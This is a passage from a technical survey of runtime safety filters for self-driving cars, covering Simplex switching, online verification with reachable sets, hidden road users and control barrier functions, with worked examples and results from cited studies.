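In the traditional Simplex architecture, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the fallback stays in control forever once the monitor has switched to it. This is sensible for a factory controller that engineers can repair before they restart it, but a car that had stopped behind a van would stay there until somebody came to fetch it. If the monitor returns control to the learned planner too readily, the two controllers can alternate endlessly.

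Suppose the planner has learned from human drivers to follow at 30 metres when both cars drive at 20 metres per second, but the monitor requires 43 metres. When the planner lets the gap fall below 43 metres, the monitor switches to the fallback, which brakes until the gap is 43 metres again. The monitor then hands control back to the planner, and the cycle repeats. The car never leaves the recoverable states, so the safety proof still holds, but the repeated braking makes the passengers feel sick and confuses the driver behind.

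One remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching to the fallback and switching back. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 works this way. Phan and colleagues used it on a rover, returning control to the learned controller only when the rover was a set distance away from the states that trigger the fallback. For an inverted pendulum and an artificial pancreas, they simulated the learned controller a number of steps ahead and returned control only if it would not trigger the fallback again in that time. They found that the exact distance or number of steps made little difference. Neither can affect safety, because the monitor still checks every command after control has returned.

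In the car-following example, hysteresis slows the cycle but doesn't end it. If the monitor requires 10 metres of extra gap before returning control, a planner that closes in at 1 metre per second uses up that extra gap in 10 seconds, and the fallback brakes again. Looking ahead works if the simulation covers more than those 10 seconds, because the monitor can then predict the next intervention. But the planner's error persists, so the fallback keeps control for as long as the car is following another one.

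A dwell time is the minimum period the fallback stays in control after each switch. Its original purpose is stability, because two controllers that each steer smoothly can produce growing swerves if they alternate too quickly for either to settle the vehicle. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) worked out a dwell time for a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 metre of its path on a pavement. The fallback steers towards a point 1 metre ahead on the path, at no more than 0.5 metres per second. They simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states, on 100 random paths each, and recorded how long the robot took to settle. They set the dwell time to 12.45 seconds, the longest the robot took to settle from a state inside the monitor's limits.

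The robot covers about 6 metres in that time, and the straight sides of the square test track are only 7.5 and 10 metres long, so a single intervention lasts for most of a side. With a learned controller whose training the researchers had deliberately cut short, the robot strayed up to 2.75 metres from the path. The filter reduced this to 0.94 metres, which is within the limit, but the average speed fell from 0.8 to 0.5 metres per second. On a gently curving track, the fully trained controller kept almost all its speed. The 0.94-metre deviation was larger than the maximum of 0.68 metres predicted from simulations, which did not cover corners as sharp as those on the track. The method can therefore underestimate the worst case, because it considers only the conditions that were sampled.

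Jäger and colleagues suggest a less restrictive alternative, an average dwell time, which permits some quick switches as long as the average interval is long enough. Cars may need something like it. A fallback that brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops a car travelling at 20 metres per second in four seconds, so with a minimum dwell time of 12 seconds, every intervention would bring the car to a full stop on the road.

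A counter can end a cycle that the planner keeps restarting, which a timer cannot do. For example, after three interventions within a minute, the monitor no longer returns control to the planner, and the fallback stops the car. On the rover built by Nesti and colleagues, the filter limits the speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second as the risk grows, and finally stops the rover. Their rule for resuming is stricter, because a human operator must acknowledge the stop before the neural network may drive again. This rules out endless oscillation, but a driverless taxi would need a remote operator and would block the street until one responded. The layered design by Eberhart and colleagues returns control in stages.

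### Verifying the plan instead of the controller

Everything so far relies on a fallback controller that engineers have verified in advance. Verifying one that brakes in a straight line is manageable. It's much harder to verify one that has to cross two lanes and stop on the shoulder, because the proof must cover every traffic situation in which the monitor might activate it.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. The fallback controller can be unverified or even faulty, because the monitor checks each plan it produces. The monitor also keeps the last plan that passed. Each time step goes as follows:

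1. The learned planner proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller adds further commands to it, for instance to steer to the side of the road and stop. The result is a complete plan that begins with the planner's command.
3. The monitor tests whether the plan is safe permanently, including after its last command, which the car would repeat forever. If so, the plan replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the monitor keeps the stored plan.
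4. The car executes the first command of the stored plan and deletes it from the plan.

The car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 30 metres behind the van. The planner proposes holding that speed for a tenth of a second, and the fallback adds full braking after that. The car would need 11 metres to stop, so the monitor accepts the plan. The car holds its speed and stores the braking commands. This repeats until the gap is 10.8 metres. The plan still needs 11 metres, so the monitor rejects it, and the car brakes with the commands it stored one step earlier.

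The proof is again an induction. The car starts with a safe plan, a safe plan stays safe after the car executes the plan's first command, and only another safe plan can replace it. Engineers don't have to compute the set of recoverable states, because the stored plan shows that the current state is recoverable. If the fallback crashes or the check takes too long, the car follows the stored plan.

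Like the original proof, this one has the weakness that it would still hold if the monitor rejected every new plan. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, called transparency. It states that the learned planner stays in control at every step if its commands are always recoverable, the fallback always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. No real system meets the last two conditions perfectly, but the theorem helps diagnose problems. If a car keeps switching away from a planner that drives well, either the fallback is failing to find plans or the monitor is rejecting safe ones.

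In one case study, neural networks steer groups of F-16 aircraft. Two of the aircraft collide without the filter, while with it 15 aircraft cross a circle staying 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that resembles a roundabout but was not programmed. As a fallback, an aircraft can circle until a person intervenes and a car can stop, but a stopped car is safe only if other vehicles avoid it. In traffic, the monitor also has a fraction of a second to check each plan against every movement its model allows other drivers to make.

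Black-Box Simplex returns control to the planner as soon as a new plan passes, even if the monitor rejected the previous one. This keeps interventions short but does not prevent oscillation. In the following example, the car would alternate between the planner's commands and the stored plan until the road ended.

### Training on the interventions

If a planner keeps triggering the fallback, the lasting solution is to change the planner. Neural Simplex, the design by Phan and colleagues, does this while the system is running. When the fallback takes over, the learned controller continues in shadow mode, proposing commands that are not executed. A simulation predicts where each command would have led, and the training algorithm heavily penalizes commands with unrecoverable results. The monitor can later return control to the retrained controller, which is less likely to repeat the mistake.

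In tests on an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues found that training a controller on its own unrecoverable actions, with a penalty, taught it to avoid them, while training it on the actions the fallback substituted for them did not. They used two reinforcement-learning algorithms, with a million time steps of training for each, then ran each trained controller from 1,000 random states for up to 500 steps. The penalised controllers completed all 1,000 runs without an unrecoverable action. Those trained on the fallback's actions produced one in every run, after about 15 steps on average. Substituting random safe actions worked no better. A likely reason is that a controller cannot learn that an action is bad if its training never includes the consequences.

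In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) nevertheless trained the planner on the interventions and found that this helps. They observe that frequent switching causes undesirable behaviour and reduces performance. It also takes a lot of computation. To look T steps ahead, the filter has to run the neural network T times. If it finds a problem, it may also have to solve two optimisation problems, one to check whether the car can still be kept safe after the planner's command and another to find a substitute command.

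The basic method lets the planner and the safety controller drive together, records what the car does, and fine-tunes the planner on the recordings until the safety controller no longer intervenes. This risks making the planner as cautious as the safety controller. The improved method therefore looks for the safe trajectory the original planner was most likely to produce and trains the planner on that. For example, a planner that takes a bend too fast learns to take it slightly more slowly, whereas the safety controller might have taught it to brake hard. The method also worked in a driving simulation where the safety controller had only an approximate model of the car.

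The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the training methods differ. Phan and colleagues trained controllers from scratch by trial and error, which requires bad examples. Zhou and colleagues used imitation to correct a planner that could already drive, and good examples are enough for that if they resemble what the planner already does. *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (2022) applies a similar idea before the car is on the road, by training the learned controller to look for actions that meet comfort and efficiency requirements without activating the safety controller.

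Retraining the planner doesn't affect the Simplex proof, but it can change any behaviour that the filter doesn't check. A retrained planner may follow other cars at a better distance but turn worse at junctions, so engineers should repeat their tests before they release it. This need for retesting is an argument against letting the planner learn while the car is in service. Retraining may also reduce interventions either by making the planner safer or by teaching it to drive dangerously in ways that the monitor doesn't detect. For example, if the monitor underestimates the speed of cyclists, penalising the planner for interventions won't teach it to leave them more room. A fall in the number of interventions is therefore good news only if a measure of safety that doesn't use the monitor's own model also improves.

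## Checking a planned trajectory before the car drives it

Black-Box Simplex checks each plan instead of relying on a verified fallback, so in traffic its monitor has to test the plan against everything other road users might do. One way to do this is online verification, which computes the set of all positions each road user could reach, rather than predicting a single path for each as most planners do. The car drives a trajectory only if it stays clear of those sets.

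Engineers cannot do this checking in advance because there are too many traffic situations. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff count them for a road with five lanes and ten other road users. Describing this scene takes 63 variables, such as positions, speeds and lane widths. If each variable could take only 20 values, there would be about 10⁸² situations. But a car is in only one situation at a time, and it can check that one while driving.

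### One cycle of the check

The check runs between the planner and the controller that steers and brakes the car. Every planning cycle has the same five steps:

1. Predict every position that each other road user could lawfully reach over the next few seconds.
2. Take the first part of the planner's trajectory and attach a fail-safe trajectory to it, such as braking to a stop behind an obstacle.
3. Compute every position that the car itself could occupy along both parts, including errors in following the trajectory.
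4. Test, for each short time interval, whether the car's positions overlap anyone else's or extend beyond the drivable area.
5. Adopt the new plan if both parts pass. Otherwise, stay on the last verified plan, which ends in its own fail-safe trajectory.

Only the part of a planned trajectory that the car will drive before the next cycle has to pass the check. Pek and Althoff explain that planners aim for a comfortable ride and allow only for the most likely movements of other road users. The full trajectory therefore often fails the check, but the first second or so is safe, which is long enough to reach the next cycle.

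Suppose a car is about to pass a parked van and will spend five seconds in the oncoming lane, covering 30 metres. A cyclist is approaching from 60 metres away at 5 metres per second. If she keeps this speed, she covers 25 metres and the car gets back into its lane in time. But if she accelerates at 1 metre per second squared up to 8 metres per second, she covers 35.5 metres and they meet while the car is still in her lane.

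The car can keep driving towards the van because it has a fail-safe trajectory that stops behind the van. At 6 metres per second, with braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car must start braking at least 3.6 metres from the van to stop behind it. If it brakes later, it can only stop beside the van, in the cyclist's path. Pek and Althoff call the time left before the car reaches the 3.6-metre point the time-to-react. They start the fail-safe trajectory at that point so that the filter intervenes as late as possible.

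### Where other road users could be

Set-based prediction begins with the physical limits on a vehicle's motion. If a vehicle can accelerate at up to *a* in any direction, then after time *t* it must be inside a circle of radius ½*at*², centred on where it would be if it had kept its speed and direction. With *a* = 8 m/s², the radius is 4 metres after one second, 16 after two and 36 after three.

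A second set accounts for road layout and traffic law. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, assume that other drivers do not reverse in their lane, enter a lane meant for the opposite direction or exceed a speed somewhat above the limit. This set leaves out how quickly a vehicle can move sideways and the circle leaves out lanes, so their overlap is much smaller than either. The overlap still contains every position the vehicle could lawfully reach, because both sets do.

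Althoff and Dolan use traffic rules to limit a road user's predicted movements only as long as that person obeys them. They stop assuming that a pedestrian will stay on the pavement once he crosses where there is no crosswalk, and they allow for a car moving backwards once its reversing lights come on. Leaving a rule out makes the predicted set larger, so the check stays valid even if engineers formalise only a small part of traffic law, but the car is then more cautious than it needs to be. Because the check assumes that people obey the included rules until they break one, it guarantees only legal safety and does not cover cases where another driver's first offence leaves the car no time to react.

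### Where the car itself could be

The car never follows its planned trajectory exactly. Althoff and Dolan reject the simplest allowance for this, a fixed margin around the vehicle, because it would have to be too wide. In a hard evasive manoeuvre, a car can end up more than a metre from its planned path, and with a margin of one metre on each side, a car 1.9 metres wide would not fit in a 3.5-metre lane.

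They instead compute the deviation for each trajectory from a model of the car and its steering controller, with bounds on sensor noise and on disturbances from rough road. The model is nonlinear, so the program cannot compute the exact set of possible deviations. For every hundredth of a second, it instead uses a linear approximation, assumes a bound on the resulting error and tests whether that bound was large enough. If the bound was too small, the program treats the trajectory as unsafe.

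The road-boundary check uses the same set. When the 1.9-metre-wide car is centred in the 3.5-metre lane, it has 0.8 metres on each side. If it can stray 0.3 metres from its trajectory and misjudge its position by 0.2 metres, 0.3 metres remain and the check passes. If the car is 4.8 metres long and turned 5 degrees relative to the lane, one corner is 0.2 metres closer to the edge, which leaves 0.1 metres. At 10 degrees, the corner is 0.4 metres closer, which is more than the 0.3 metres available, so the check fails.

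This result depends on the map being accurate. If roadworks barriers narrow the lane by half a metre on one side and are missing from the map, the check still finds 0.3 metres to spare, although the car could end up 0.2 metres past the barriers. The check can treat the barriers as obstacles if the sensors detect them; otherwise it will approve the trajectory.

Roadworks can also make the predictions about other road users wrong. When signs send oncoming traffic into the car's lane, the check still assumes that each driver will stay out of that lane until she has entered it. The fail-safe trajectory may also be unusable. In one of the motorway simulations by Pek and colleagues, it swerves onto the shoulder, which wouldn't work if the shoulder were closed. A car that relies on online verification therefore also needs to detect when the map doesn't match the street, and it should slow down when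 that happens.

### Why the car always has a safe plan

The guarantee rests on the same induction as Black-Box Simplex, in which the car replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan. While the car drives one plan, the computer checks the next, which branches off where the car will be when the check finishes. If the new plan fails the check, the old one is still valid, because the earlier check already covered everything other road users could lawfully do in the meantime.

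Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving*, prove the same property for a planner that accepts a low probability of collision in order to drive efficiently. It plans a few seconds ahead, and the car carries out the first command only if a fail-safe trajectory will still exist afterwards. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility, meaning that if there is a solution at one time step, there is also one at the next.

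The plan ends after a few seconds, but the car has to stay safe after that. A three-second trajectory could avoid every collision and still end at 20 metres per second, five metres from a wall. The fail-safe trajectory must therefore end in an invariably safe state, which Pek and Althoff define as a collision-free state from which the car can avoid collisions at all later times. It is a kind of recoverable state that the computer recalculates for the current traffic.

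Computing all invariably safe states exactly would take too long, so Pek and Althoff compute a smaller set that is certain to contain only such states. The sets for other road users are too large and the set of safe end states is too small. Either error can make the check reject a safe plan, but neither can make it approve an unsafe one.

A standing car is often, but not always, in an invariably safe state. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) points out that stopping is not safe while a car is crossing or joining another lane. The car must either stop before the lane or be certain to have enough time to complete the manoeuvre.

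The car also has to compute the fail-safe trajectory within a fraction of a second. Pek and Althoff rule out machine learning for this, because the method must always finish on time and inspectors must be able to audit it. They use convex optimisation, in which a solver cannot get stuck on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. To make the problem convex, they plan forward and sideways movement separately. In complicated manoeuvres the two depend on each other, so planning them separately may produce a trajectory that the car cannot drive. Pek and Althoff therefore use only simple evasive manoeuvres.

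The stored plan also protects against some hardware faults. Pek and colleagues keep the last fail-safe trajectory in a redundant memory, so the car can carry it out if the computer that checks new plans breaks down. The car still needs working brakes and steering, and must know where it is.

### Tests on full-size cars

Althoff and Dolan tested their method on a Cadillac SRX at a former steel site in Pittsburgh. In 27 manoeuvres at 7.5 metres per second, the car changed lanes to get around an obstacle and then changed back. Fourteen of these manoeuvres took place on a stretch with potholes and loose tarmac. The obstacle and two other cars were simulated so that a failure would not cause a real crash.

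In the first scenario, an oncoming car was 110 to 120 metres away and the check approved the manoeuvre. In the second, the oncoming car was 25 metres closer, so the check rejected the manoeuvre, and the test car's verified plan was to stop behind the obstacle. In the third, the oncoming car strayed into the test car's lane after 5.9 seconds. The check dropped the assumption that the oncoming car would stay in its lane, and found that the test car could stop before the oncoming car could reach it.

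Speed was the main weakness. Checking the 7.5-second manoeuvre took a laptop 4.2 seconds, which is 1.79 times faster than driving it, so a new plan could begin no sooner than 4.2 seconds later, about 32 metres down the road. Althoff and Dolan note that if a child steps into the street, the result has to be ready within about 0.1 seconds. They planned to store a few evasive manoeuvres checked in advance. Planners in this field produce 20 or more trajectories a second, and Pek and Althoff later described their own technique as fast enough for real-time use.

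The bounds on sensor error are another weak point. For position and heading, Althoff and Dolan used limits that contain 99.7% of readings if the errors are normally distributed. If readings were independent and arrived 20 times a second, one would fall outside the limits about every 17 seconds. A single such reading rarely matters to a moving car, but the proof does not cover it. Althoff and Dolan left it to later work to establish the bounds on disturbances through extensive test drives.

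Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, reports more than a hundred tests with a BMW 7 Series, including tests with a stationary obstacle, simulated vehicles and simulated pedestrians. Some planners were deliberately bad, including one that ignored all other road users and another that produced random steering and acceleration. The car still drove only verified trajectories. This is good evidence that the safety layer does not depend on the planner's quality, but tests with simulated pedestrians cannot show whether the sensors would have detected real ones.

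In their 2020 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues moved to city traffic. According to Tech Briefs, they built a simulation from data an autonomous vehicle collected while driving through Munich. Scimex's *Could a new algorithm make self-driving cars accident-proof?* reports that the algorithm never proposed an unsafe route, but that it works only if human drivers obey the law. Recorded traffic is more varied than anything an engineer would invent, but it does not react. If the simulated car brakes, a recorded driver behind it will not slow down, so this kind of test shows little about how a cautious car affects the people around it.

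### Racing cars with and without the filter

Musau and colleagues used reachable sets in a simpler way on their one-tenth-scale racing cars. Their filter checks the controller's current command rather than a planned trajectory. It assumes that the car will hold that command for one second and computes a chain of boxes that contain every position the car could reach. If a box overlaps a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of an opponent, a fallback takes over and steers towards the widest gap.

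They simulated three controllers: one that follows a fixed path, a neural network that steers from camera images, and one that heads for the widest gap. Each controller drove 60 one-minute runs without the filter and 60 with it, at three speeds, with and without obstacles. The table gives the total number of runs that ended in a collision.

| Controller | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
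| Fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The filter helped the two controllers that often crashed, but the gap follower did slightly worse with it. With the filter on, the gap follower collided ten times, all at the lowest speed with the smaller number of opponents, where it had not crashed on its own. The fallback drove at no more than 0.3 metres per second and the opponents at 0.5, so the opponents may have run into the slower car, but the study does not establish the cause. Musau and colleagues had not verified the fallback, so a collision with the filter on does not contradict the Simplex proof.

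Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, tested four learned controllers on a track without opponents. With the filter on, the car collided in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs, 53 of them at the highest speed with controllers trained by imitation. A real model car had no collisions in 80 runs, but the learned controllers drove it only 9 to 26% of the time on average, depending on the controller and settings, so these runs mainly tested the fallback.

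The narrow track was one reason for this. Most of it was less than a metre wide, and a car travelling at 1 metre per second covers more than that width in the one second the filter looks ahead. Another reason was that the filter assumed a constant command. In a bend, a car that held its steering for a full second might hit the wall, so the filter intervenes even when the controller would have corrected the steering a tenth of a second later and avoided the wall.

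The same assumption can make the filter too permissive. A command may cause no collision for one second but leave the car unable to avoid one afterwards. Musau and colleagues removed the remaining collisions by looking further ahead, but the fallback then drove much more of the time. Attaching a fail-safe trajectory to the planner's next step addresses both errors. The check no longer depends on the planner repeating itself, and the filter approves the step only if the car can still reach safety afterwards.

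### People the car cannot see

The checks described so far apply to road users that the sensors have detected. To cover the others, the check has to assume that any obstruction may hide a road user. Orzechowski and his co-authors do this for vehicles by placing an imaginary one wherever the edge of the car's field of view crosses a relevant lane. It could be anywhere along that edge, at any speed from zero to 10% above the limit. The check then predicts its reachable set as it would for a real vehicle.

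They tried this in simulations of three junctions. In one, a container hides traffic on the main road until the car is about 2 metres from joining it. Without the imaginary vehicle, the car approaches at its normal speed of about 9 metres per second and brakes too late when it sees another car, so it avoids a crash only if the other driver reacts. With the imaginary vehicle, it slows to about 2.4 metres per second and can stop if another car is coming.

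Part of this caution is avoidable. In another simulation, a passing vehicle briefly blocks the view of a lane that the car has just seen. The method treats the lane as if it had never been visible, so the car slows down more than it has to. Orzechowski and colleagues suggest tracking hidden areas over time, because if a lane was empty a second ago, a vehicle can only have got a limited distance into it since.

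Pedestrians are harder because they can come out of almost any gap, and the proof depends on which of their movements count as lawful. Orzechowski and colleagues consider only hidden road users with right of way, and Althoff and Dolan assume that pedestrians stay on pavements and crosswalks until they are seen elsewhere. Under these assumptions, a car may pass a row of parked vehicles at full speed, and the proof still holds if a child runs out and the car hits her. To protect the child, engineers have to include her in the prediction even if she does not have right of way.

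This check limits how fast the car can drive. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica was travelling at 17 miles per hour (7.6 metres per second) when a child emerged from between vehicles, and the car struck the child. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 7.4 metres to stop from that speed. The table gives the highest speed from which such a car could stop for a person who appears at different distances.

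| Distance at which the person appears | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 3 m | 4.0 m/s (9 mph) |
| 5 m | 5.8 m/s (13 mph) |
| 7.4 m | 7.6 m/s (17 mph) |
| 10 m | 9.3 m/s (21 mph) |

These figures are for an imaginary car and are not evidence of what Waymo's software computed. Under a strict guarantee that assumes a child could appear 3 metres ahead at any moment, the car would have to drive at 9 miles per hour past every row of parked vehicles, and 200 metres of street would take 50 seconds instead of 26. That speed may be appropriate outside a school at the end of the day, but on every street in a city it would make the car nearly useless as a taxi. Designers of a practical filter therefore have to limit where it allows for hidden pedestrians or accept some risk. Leaving more room beside the parked vehicles also helps, because the child then has further to run before she is in the car's path.

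### The cost of looking further ahead

The check has to predict other road users until the fail-safe trajectory reaches safety, so a gentler manoeuvre needs a longer prediction. Orzechowski and colleagues chose to brake at 4 metres per second squared, which stops a car from 9 metres per second in 2.25 seconds. If another vehicle can accelerate at 10 metres per second squared, the circle containing its possible positions has a radius of 25 metres by then. Braking half as hard takes twice as long, and the radius grows to 101 metres. Lanes and speed limits shrink these circles, but a car that brakes more gently will still reject more plans and brake more often for things that never happen. Harder braking shortens the prediction, so the car intervenes less often, but each intervention is more unpleasant.

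Uncertainty about the car itself has a similar effect. When Musau and colleagues' filter treated its model of the car as exact, it let the camera-based network drive 80% of the time. When it allowed for a 25% error in the model's parameters, the predicted area grew more than sixfold and the network's share of driving time fell to 56%. With a 45% error and a realistic estimate of the car's position, the network drove less than 2% of the time. Measuring the car's behaviour more accurately can therefore prevent false interventions without weakening the guarantee.

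In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff start with a coarse model that gives a quick, cautious answer, then refine the model for as long as time allows. This suits city traffic, where the number of road users changes constantly. If time runs out, the car still has a usable answer, though it may be too cautious.

*Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (Da, 2022) argues that checking a planned trajectory against every position other cars could reach is too cautious in principle. Suppose a car is about to overtake a slower one in the next lane. The slower car might change lanes, so within a few seconds the positions it could reach cover both lanes. No single trajectory gets past it safely in every case, so the faster car has to stay behind. A human driver would overtake, because the slower car cannot be in both lanes at once.

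Da solves this by checking a strategy, which assigns a trajectory to each possible future. If the slower car stays in its lane, the faster one passes. If it pulls out, the faster one brakes or uses the other lane. Each trajectory has to be safe only in its own future, but the trajectories for two futures must be identical until the car could have noticed the difference, allowing for sensor delay. Da proves that a car following such a strategy avoids collisions if one of the predicted futures comes true. Da also reports simulations of left turns and merging in which the planner made progress where one using the usual check got stuck.

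The disadvantage of a strategy is that the car's sensors must work for the whole manoeuvre. A stored fail-safe trajectory stays clear of everywhere others could lawfully move, so the car can complete it without new information about them. A strategy is useless once the sensors fail, because the car can no longer tell which of the possible futures is happening. Da acknowledges this problem and wants a separate fallback, but concedes that when the sensors fail, there may be no trajectory that avoids every predicted set. To let the car overtake, engineers who adopt the strategy accept a small risk that the sensors will fail halfway through the manoeuvre.

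## Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Rejecting a plan or switching to a fallback often changes how the car drives more than safety requires. If the planner follows another car slightly too closely, easing off the accelerator may be enough. A correcting filter looks for the smallest change to the planner's command that keeps the car safe. Most such filters use a control barrier function, a measure of safety that the filter keeps from falling too fast.

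### How a barrier function limits a command

A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state of the car. The number is zero or positive if the state is safe and negative if it is not. The filter permits a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the limit, h is small and may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. With α = 0.5 per second, h can lose at most 39% of its value in a second, so it never becomes negative.

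Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed this condition with cars in mind. Older conditions did not let h fall anywhere in the safe set, which is too strict for driving. For car-following, they use

h = gap − 1.8 × speed

which is the half-the-speedometer rule again, with the speed in metres per second. Under the older conditions, a car travelling at 20 metres per second would have to brake at 2.8 metres per second squared when it was still 100 metres behind a car doing 15.

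Suppose instead that the gap is 40 metres and α is 0.5. Then h = 40 − 36 = 4 metres. The gap shrinks by 5 metres per second, and if the car accelerates at u, the term 1.8 × speed grows by 1.8u per second. The condition becomes

−5 − 1.8u ≥ −0.5 × 4

so u can be at most −1.67. The car has to brake at 1.67 metres per second squared or harder.

To choose the command, the filter solves a quadratic program, which minimises a squared quantity under linear conditions:

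minimise (u − u_p)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

Here u_p is the planner's command, and u_min and u_max are the limits of the brakes and the engine. If the planner commands braking at 2 metres per second squared, the filter changes nothing. If it commands a constant speed, the filter brakes at 1.67 metres per second squared. When acceleration is the only command, the filter takes the smaller of the planner's value and the highest acceleration the safety condition allows. It needs a solver when it has to set steering and braking together, with a separate condition for each obstacle and road edge.

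The table gives the highest acceleration that the condition permits at 20 metres per second, in metres per second squared. Negative values mean braking.

| Gap | Lead car at 15 m/s | Lead car at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 3.9 | −1.7 |
| 50 m | 1.1 | −4.4 |
| 46 m | 0 | −5.6 |
| 40 m | −1.7 | −7.2 |
| 36 m | −2.8 | −8.3 |

Behind the faster car, the planner may hold a constant speed until the gap shrinks to 46 metres. The required braking then increases gradually. A larger α delays the intervention. With α = 2, the planner could still accelerate at 1.67 metres per second squared at a gap of 40 metres.

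The gradual limit also prevents the cycle in which a planner keeps narrowing the gap and a fallback keeps widening it. If both cars drive at 20 metres per second and the planner's target gap is 30 metres, the filter lets the car close in more and more slowly until the gap is almost 36 metres, and holds it there.

### When no command is permitted

With the lead car at 5 metres per second and a gap of 40 metres, the filter requires braking at 7.2 metres per second squared. If the car can brake at no more than 6, the quadratic program is infeasible, meaning it has no solution. The safety proof assumes that a permitted command exists at every step, so it no longer applies.

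In this example, braking can still keep the car safe. The formula for h, unlike the RSS distance, ignores the lead car's speed, so h is 4 metres whatever that speed is. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the slow car keeps its speed, h falls to 2.5 metres and then rises again. The program has no solution because α = 0.5 allows h to fall by at most 2 metres per second, and even under full braking it initially falls by 4.2 metres per second. With α = 1.1, there would be a solution. There would also have been one if the slow car had been in view from 66 metres away, because the filter would have started earlier and never required more than 2.9 metres per second squared. This kind of infeasibility arises when something changes suddenly, such as when a slow car cuts in.

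Sometimes no choice of α can prevent a crash. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, 60 metres behind a stationary one, has h = 6 metres and counts as safe, but it needs 75 metres to stop when braking at 6 metres per second squared. The gap the formula requires grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at high speeds the set the formula counts as safe contains states from which a crash is unavoidable.

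One remedy is to verify in advance that the set is control invariant, which Hobbs and colleagues define to mean that some achievable command keeps the system inside it. For car-following, Ames and colleagues derive a second barrier function that accounts for the brake limit. As long as this function is non-negative, the car can keep the required gap without braking harder than allowed. For lane-keeping, they account for how far a car drifts sideways before its steering can stop it. A car that drifts at 1 metre per second and can accelerate sideways at no more than 2 metres per second squared moves another 25 centimetres, so the filter must act at least that far from the edge.

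Deriving a barrier function is manageable for one car following another, but much harder for a busy junction. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, note that no general method produces a valid barrier function when commands have limits, so engineers often use candidates that haven't been proven valid.

These candidates can still work well in tests. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a deliberately undertrained planner's average number of collisions ranged from 7.0 to 28.6 across four simulated scenarios without the filter, and was zero in all four with it. But each scenario had only five 30-second runs, too few to show that the program always has a solution.

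### Looking ahead along a backup manoeuvre

A filter can avoid the need for a precomputed set by simulating a backup policy, a fixed manoeuvre such as braking to a stop along the route. This policy does the job of the fallback controller. At each step, the filter predicts what would happen if the car carried out the planner's command once and then followed the backup policy. Xu and colleagues define B as the smallest safety margin along the backup manoeuvre and require that

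B(next) ≥ (1 − λ) × B(now)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the margin that the car may use up in one step.

This program always has a solution if the car starts with B at zero or above. As with a stored safe plan, the filter has already simulated the rest of the backup manoeuvre after its first step, so the smallest margin in that remainder cannot be lower than before. The backup command therefore satisfies the condition for all obstacles and road edges at once.

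In the earlier example, a car approaches a stopped van at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. At a gap of 12 metres, it could stop with a margin of 2 metres. Holding its speed for a tenth of a second would reduce that margin to 1 metre. A switching monitor accepts the command to hold speed because the car can still stop. With λ = 0.2, the correcting filter has to preserve 1.6 metres of the margin, so it brakes at 3.0 metres per second squared. The braking builds up over about a second as the car approaches.

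The smoothness comes more from λ than from correcting the command. With λ = 1, the filter only has to keep the next state recoverable. At a gap of 10.8 metres, it would brake at about 1 metre per second squared, where a switching filter would brake at 5, but one step later it too would need full braking.

A predictive safety filter searches for a whole sequence of commands instead of using a backup manoeuvre fixed in advance. The sequence must end in a state known to be safe, as a fail-safe trajectory must, and its first command must be as close as possible to the planner's. In the example with the slow car 40 metres ahead, the filter would find that the self-driving car can hold its speed for another tenth of a second and then brake without h becoming negative, provided that the slow car does not brake. The search permits more than a fixed manoeuvre does because it can combine braking and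 steering in any way, but it requires solving a larger optimisation problem.

Xu and colleagues tested their backup-policy filter in simulations of a roundabout with 16 vehicles and a junction with 12. They chose learned planners that had collided 2.2 to 2.8 times per kilometre during training. The filter prevented every collision, while the filters they compared it with allowed collisions, lost their guarantee or braked fully far more often. In a simulation using recorded traffic from 1,264 vehicles at the roundabout, the filtered planners had no collisions, and their median travel time was 14% shorter than the human drivers'.

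Part of this efficiency comes from treating vehicles as rectangles. Many filters simplify the geometry by covering each car with circles, which makes it effectively wider. With three circles, a car 4.6 metres long and 2 metres wide is treated as 2.5 metres wide, leaving 0.5 metres on each side of a 3.5-metre lane instead of 0.75. The speed advantage also depends on all vehicles running the filter and exchanging their positions and routes without delay. The guarantee relies on the same conditions, so it does not extend to traffic with human drivers.

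The size of a violation can also guide training, because it indicates how unsafe a command is before anything goes wrong. Without a filter, planners that Xu and colleagues trained with a penalty based on B collided 0.05 times per kilometre, compared with 0.71 for a penalty based on an ordinary barrier condition. The rate with the B penalty rose to 0.59 on a map not used in training, so these planners still need the filter.

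### Several backup manoeuvres at once
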